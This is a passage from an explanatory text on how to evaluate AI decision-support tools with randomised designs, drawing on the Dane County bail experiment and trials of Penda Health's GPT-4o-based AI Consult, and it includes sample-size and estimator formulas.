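The AI-alone value is harder to find, because clinicians don't always give the recommended drug in either half. The system in these clinics recommends A to everyone. For patients whose clinicians see the recommendation, the worst-case bounds are the 32% and 62% calculated earlier. The half where the recommendation is hidden gives a second pair of bounds for the same population, and the analyst can keep the tighter bound on each side. If clinicians without the system give A only to robust patients, the second pair is 30% and 80%, so the analyst keeps both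 of the original bounds. If they give A to everyone, the AI-alone value is exactly the 40% observed in the hidden half.

Hiding a recommendation is easy to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, but much harder when it clearly does. In the earlier example of a warning system, staff could always prevent the bad outcome, but retraining the model on the results made the warnings stop. Hiding the warnings for a random tenth of patients would give the developer cases unaffected by warnings to retrain on, but it would also cause about 28 preventable bad outcomes per 1,000 patients.

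### The Dane County bail experiment

The bail study by Ben-Michael and colleagues used this design. A formula based on age and criminal history recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the arrested person go without a deposit. In each of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge had a 50% chance of seeing the recommendation.

The judge set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. The 5.6-point rise in agreement therefore reflects a change in which defendants were given cash bail more than a change in how many were.

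To measure accuracy, the researchers counted two kinds of mistake. A judge can release someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or set cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The court can't observe the second kind, because it never sees how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

Randomisation solves this for the comparison between the judge with and without advice. The share of people who would behave well on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of them either gets a signature bond and behaves well, which the court can see, or gets cash bail unnecessarily. If the first share is two points lower when the judge sees the advice, the second must be two points higher:

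P(unnecessary bail | shown) − P(unnecessary bail | hidden) = P(released and behaved | hidden) − P(released and behaved | shown).

This is how the researchers found that the advice didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

The researchers could calculate only bounds on the difference in error rates between the formula alone and the judge. Cases where the two agreed don't affect this difference. When the formula recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, the outcome showed which was right. The only unknowns are the cases where the formula recommended release and the judge set cash bail, which were 9.4% of cases without the advice and 7.4% with it. Each of these could count for or against the formula, so the range for the difference is at most about 15 percentage points wide (twice 7.4).

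That was narrow enough to show that the formula alone would have set bail unnecessarily too often. Its overall error rate for new violent crime was also significantly higher than the judge's. Which of the two is preferable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The evidence favoured the judge only if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release for missed court dates, and at least 0.35 times as bad for new violent crime. No weighting between 0.01 and 100 favoured the formula.

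The same data can test a rule that the court never used, as long as someone can compute the rule's recommendations afterwards. The researchers gave the same facts to the language model Llama 3, and following its recommendations would also have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. They describe all these results as an illustration of the method because the experiment's data were still interim.

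The design assumes that seeing the advice in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible, and they cite earlier evidence consistent with it. But a judge who sees the formula's advice in half of all cases could still learn what it would probably recommend in the rest.

### How many patients it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between outcome rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

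n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group. Detecting 50% remission against 45% takes about 1,560 per group.

That calculation assumes the system changes every patient's treatment. Suppose a change of treatment raises the chance of remission by five points, but showing the recommendation changes treatment for only 30% of patients. The difference between the groups shrinks to 1.5 points, and the trial needs about 17,300 patients per group, 11 times as many. If showing the recommendation changed treatment for only 5.6% of patients, similar to the shift in agreement in Dane County, the trial would need almost 500,000 per group.

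### Randomising clinicians or clinics

A clinician who sees recommendations for half of their patients may treat the other half differently as a result. Those other patients then no longer show what care would be like without the system, so the estimated effect of deployment is usually too small.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, provides direct evidence of such learning. Its AI Consult software sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, at several points in each visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for optional advice, and red for a serious concern that the clinician must read before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied visits by clinicians with and without the tool. Among clinicians who had it, the share of visits in which a first check came back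 red fell from 45% to 35% over 11 weeks. Among the others, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the software pointed them out.

Penda could measure this because the software also ran in a "shadow mode" for the control group, logging its advice without showing it. Any clinic that hides recommendations should also log them, because without them an analyst can't tell how often clinicians would have disagreed with the advice, or calculate bounds on the AI-alone value.

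Randomising clinicians, as the AID-ME trial did, keeps this learning out of the control group, as long as clinicians don't pass on what they learn. Randomising whole clinics protects against that too. The price is a larger trial, because patients who share a clinician or a clinic tend to have similar outcomes. The required number of patients is multiplied by a design effect of

1 + (m − 1)c,

where m is the number of patients in each cluster and c is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients in the same cluster. The planners of a later trial at Penda assumed a design effect of 1.5 for about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of only 0.006. If they had randomised the 16 clinics instead, with almost 600 patients in each, the same correlation would have given a design effect of about 4.3.

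### Two studies of AI Consult

That trial is the larger test of whether AI Consult helps patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma and deliver much of Kenya's primary care. Both studies estimate a deployment effect, but on different outcomes.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
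|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinicians | 106, randomised within each clinic | 103, randomised in blocks of four to eight |
| Size | Almost 40,000 visits, of which physicians rated 5,666 | 9,691 patients |
| Main outcome | Errors visible in the visit's records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it |
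| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

In the trial, treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians decided which cases counted without knowing which group each patient was in. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the result was not statistically significant.

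The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio favours the tool. One likely reason is that the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the control group. The suggestion of a benefit therefore depends on the statistical model as well as on the randomisation.

The trial was also too small to settle the question. The planners designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Detecting a fall of that size, from 2.0% to 1.5%, would take about 16,000 patients per group with the same design effect, more than three times as many as the trial had. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest change in them would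 take over 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

AI Consult did improve the records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) when clinicians had the tool. The earlier study also found an improvement, but there was no significant difference in how patients said they felt in follow-up calls. After eight days, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, and about 60% of patients had no answer on record. Better records may mean better care, but a tool that checks the notes and flags missing information also tends to make care look better on paper. A developer who validated the system on note quality alone would have reached a much more favourable conclusion than one who used patients' outcomes.

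Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. In the trial, reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. In the earlier study, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% in the first month, which was not significant, but it reached 12.7% after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. The effect of a deployment therefore depends on the training and management around the software as well as on the software itself.

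Earlier use of the tool may also have weakened the comparison. The trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in its control group had probably just spent 11 weeks using AI Consult. If they remembered what they had learned, the control group did not represent clinicians who had never had the system.

Running the model cost about four US cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. Recruitment and follow-up were harder than covering the model's cost. The trial required written consent from both patients and clinicians. Of the eligible patients, 322 declined, and the researchers excluded another 570 because their clinicians hadn't consented. The earlier study relied on Penda's general consent form, which an ethics committee accepted because the roll-out would have happened anyway and the data were routine.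 The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, says the findings still need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

### Randomising which recommendation appears

A clinic can learn how a different version of the system would perform in use by randomising the recommendation itself. Showing or hiding one version's advice doesn't reveal this. When a model predicts almost the same outcome for its top few treatments, the software picks one of them at random, shows it as the recommendation R, and records the probability q(R|X). The clinician can still override the recommendation.

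The analyst then weights patients by their recommendations instead of their treatments. For a recommendation rule ρ, the estimator is

V̂_use(ρ) = (1/n) Σ 1{Rᵢ = ρ(Xᵢ)} Yᵢ / q(Rᵢ|Xᵢ).

The estimator's expected value is the average outcome if every clinician saw the recommendations of ρ and then did as they thought best. The proof is the earlier one for inverse-propensity weighting, with the recommendation in place of the treatment. Unconfoundedness holds because a random number generator chose among the recommendations. Clinicians' private reasons for overriding no longer cause bias, because the outcome being estimated includes the effects of overrides. It also includes any direct effect of the advice, such as making a patient more hopeful.

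Suppose, as before, that robust patients have a 60% chance of remission on either drug, and frail patients have a 20% chance on A and 40% on B. Half the patients are frail, but the log doesn't record frailty. For each of 2,000 patients, the system recommends A or B by coin flip. When it recommends A, clinicians follow it for 90% of robust patients and 50% of frail ones. When it recommends B, they follow it for 70% of robust patients and all frail ones.

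| Patients grouped by | Number | Remissions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation: A | 1,000 | 450 | 45% |
| Recommendation: B | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Treatment: A | 850 | 410 | 48.2% |
| Treatment: B | 1,150 | 540 | 47.0% |

Comparing treatments makes A look slightly better, because clinicians steered frail patients away from it, but a comparison of recommendations shows, correctly, that recommending B raises remission by five points. Neither comparison shows what the remission rate would be if the AI decided alone.

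Analysts can use one log to estimate the value of many rules, including "recommend the same drug to everyone". They could therefore test whether a personalised ranking does better than a fixed one, provided that the software sometimes tried the fixed choice for each kind of patient. If the software sometimes shows no recommendation, with a recorded probability, they can also estimate the deployment effect from the same log.

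Randomising recommendations also helps when high adherence leaves too little overlap. In the earlier log of 10,000 patients, a new version of the model would change the recommendation for 2,000 of them. With 95% adherence, the effective sample size for the new version's AI-alone value was 2,065. Suppose the software instead shows clinicians the new recommendation for each of those 2,000 patients with probability 0.2. About 400 patients then get the new recommendation, each with a weight of 5, and the effective sample size for the new version's value in use is about 5,600. The comparison between versions still depends on the 2,000 patients for whom they differ, but the 400 who get the new recommendation are now chosen at random.

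Patients lose little if the software randomises only between close alternatives. If the second choice is two percentage points worse, as the model predicts, showing it for 400 patients would lead to at most eight fewer remissions. If the model's ranking is wrong, patients may benefit. A clinic that later shifts the probabilities towards the better-performing recommendation would need the adaptive weighting described earlier to calculate its confidence intervals.

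The estimator also assumes that clinicians respond to a recommendation in the same way whichever rule produced it, which may not be true. Clinicians who know that the software breaks near-ties at random may follow it less often. They may also come to trust a new version that gives consistently good advice, and follow it more often than they followed the same advice during the experiment. The clinic should still tell clinicians about the randomisation, because they remain responsible for the prescription.

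### Can a language model's own randomness do the job?

A language model usually picks each word at random according to probabilities it computes, so it may recommend different drugs when asked twice about the same patient. In principle, this variation can serve as randomisation without any added mechanism, because the probabilities depend only on the model and the text it receives.

The probability q is hard to know because it is the sum of the probabilities of every possible answer that recommends drug B, whatever the wording. The one answer in the log contributes only a small part of that sum. The developer can estimate q by running the same model on the same text many times. If 10 of 200 runs recommend B, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 8%, so the patient's weight could be anywhere from 12 to 50.

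Most clinical systems also use settings that allow little randomness in their outputs. The Penda trial ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely word, and lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises the odds between two words to the tenth power. If words A and B have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, the model chooses A 98.3% of the time at 0.1. If the probabilities are 70% and 30%, it chooses B about once in 4,800 times. The Llama 3 test in the bail study used a setting that always gives the same answer to the same input, so its outputs contained no randomisation.

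To use this randomness, a clinic would have to log:

- the complete text sent to the model, including the clinician's free-text notes and any fixed instructions
- the exact model version and sampling settings
- the first answer, even if the clinician asked for another
- the probability of each possible recommendation, estimated before the supplier retires that version

The complete text matters because it can contain a confounder. If a clinician's note mentions frailty, the model may recommend B more often, and a log that kept only age and diagnosis would omit the reason. Repeated answers also complicate the analysis. AI Consult ran again whenever a clinician moved on from certain fields, so its later advice depended partly on how the clinician had responded to earlier advice. An analyst would have to use only the first answer or treat the visit as a series of decisions.

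It is simpler to have the model score the options and let a separate random number generator choose among those with close scores. The software can then calculate q exactly and store it with the recommendation. Estimating q by rerunning the model 200 times would cost about eight dollars per patient at Penda's prices.

### Choosing where to randomise

Randomising every case wastes effort on patients for whom the advice changes nothing. Suppose clinicians enter an intended treatment first, and it differs from the recommendation for 40% of patients. The clinic can show or hide the recommendation at random for those patients only. If three quarters of them switch when they see it, treatment still changes for 30% of all patients, as in the earlier example. Assuming the same 45% starting rate, the difference between the two randomised groups is 3.75 points, and detecting it takes about 2,800 patients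 per group. The clinic would need to screen about 14,000 patients to find that many, compared with almost 35,000 if it randomised everybody.

Old logs can help choose which cases to randomise. *Budgeted Active Experimentation for Treatment Effect Estimation from Observational and Randomized Data* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for organisations that have large biased logs but can run only a small experiment. It scores candidates highly if the current model is uncertain about the treatment's effect on them, if the existing data include few people like them, or if past practice nearly always made the same treatment decision for such people. The highest-scoring candidates enter the experiment, which assigns treatment with known probabilities kept away from zero and one. The method then updates the model and picks the next group.

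This design is appealing because hidden confounding in the old log can waste some of the budget without biasing the experiment. Gao and colleagues say that the randomised data alone should identify the effect, but their published algorithm trains its final model on both sources, which could let the confounding back in. A clinic that wants an unbiased evaluation should score rules on the randomised patients only. It should also give every kind of patient some chance of entering the experiment, because a rule's value for the whole population can't be estimated from the hardest cases alone. Gao and colleagues also prove that, however well the cases are chosen, the error can't in general shrink faster than √(d/B), where B is the number of people in the experiment and d measures how complicated the differences in effect are. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many people.

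Records from an earlier experiment can also show whether a more elaborate one is worthwhile. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) used doubly robust estimates from simulated fixed trials to predict whether an adaptive experiment would do better. Adapting to people's characteristics helped when treatment effects varied from person to person and gave little benefit otherwise.

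### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

A developer may want to know whether a model's predictions affect outcomes before retraining it on those outcomes. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning predictions by coin flip while collecting data, before anyone trains or deploys a model. If outcomes differ between patients assigned high and low predictions by more than chance would explain, the predictions must have influenced them. Comparing patients by the predictions a model gives them can't show this, because those predictions depend on the patients' characteristics.

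They estimate the minimum number of cases per group as

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates after each prediction, and 3.84 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. For rates of 45% and 50%, this gives 766 per group, about half the 1,560 calculated earlier. The formula finds the size at which a typical result only just reaches significance, so a test that small would miss a real effect about half the time. Planners who want an 80% chance of detection should double it.

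Whatever the sample size, some effects are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these ranges "regions of indistinguishability". With 1,000 patients per group and outcome rates near one half, their formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 4.4 percentage points. The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way. If a forecast of a poor outcome prompted better care for half the patients and led staff to give up on the other half, the effects could cancel out and the test would detect no effect.

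Showing doctors invented predictions is hard to defend when it could lead them to withdraw treatment, and the paper acknowledges that such tests may be unethical or too expensive. A clinic with a working model can instead randomly show or hide the model's real predictions, so that no clinician acts on a made-up one. This tests only whether seeing the predictions changes outcomes, but that is what the developer needs to know before retraining.
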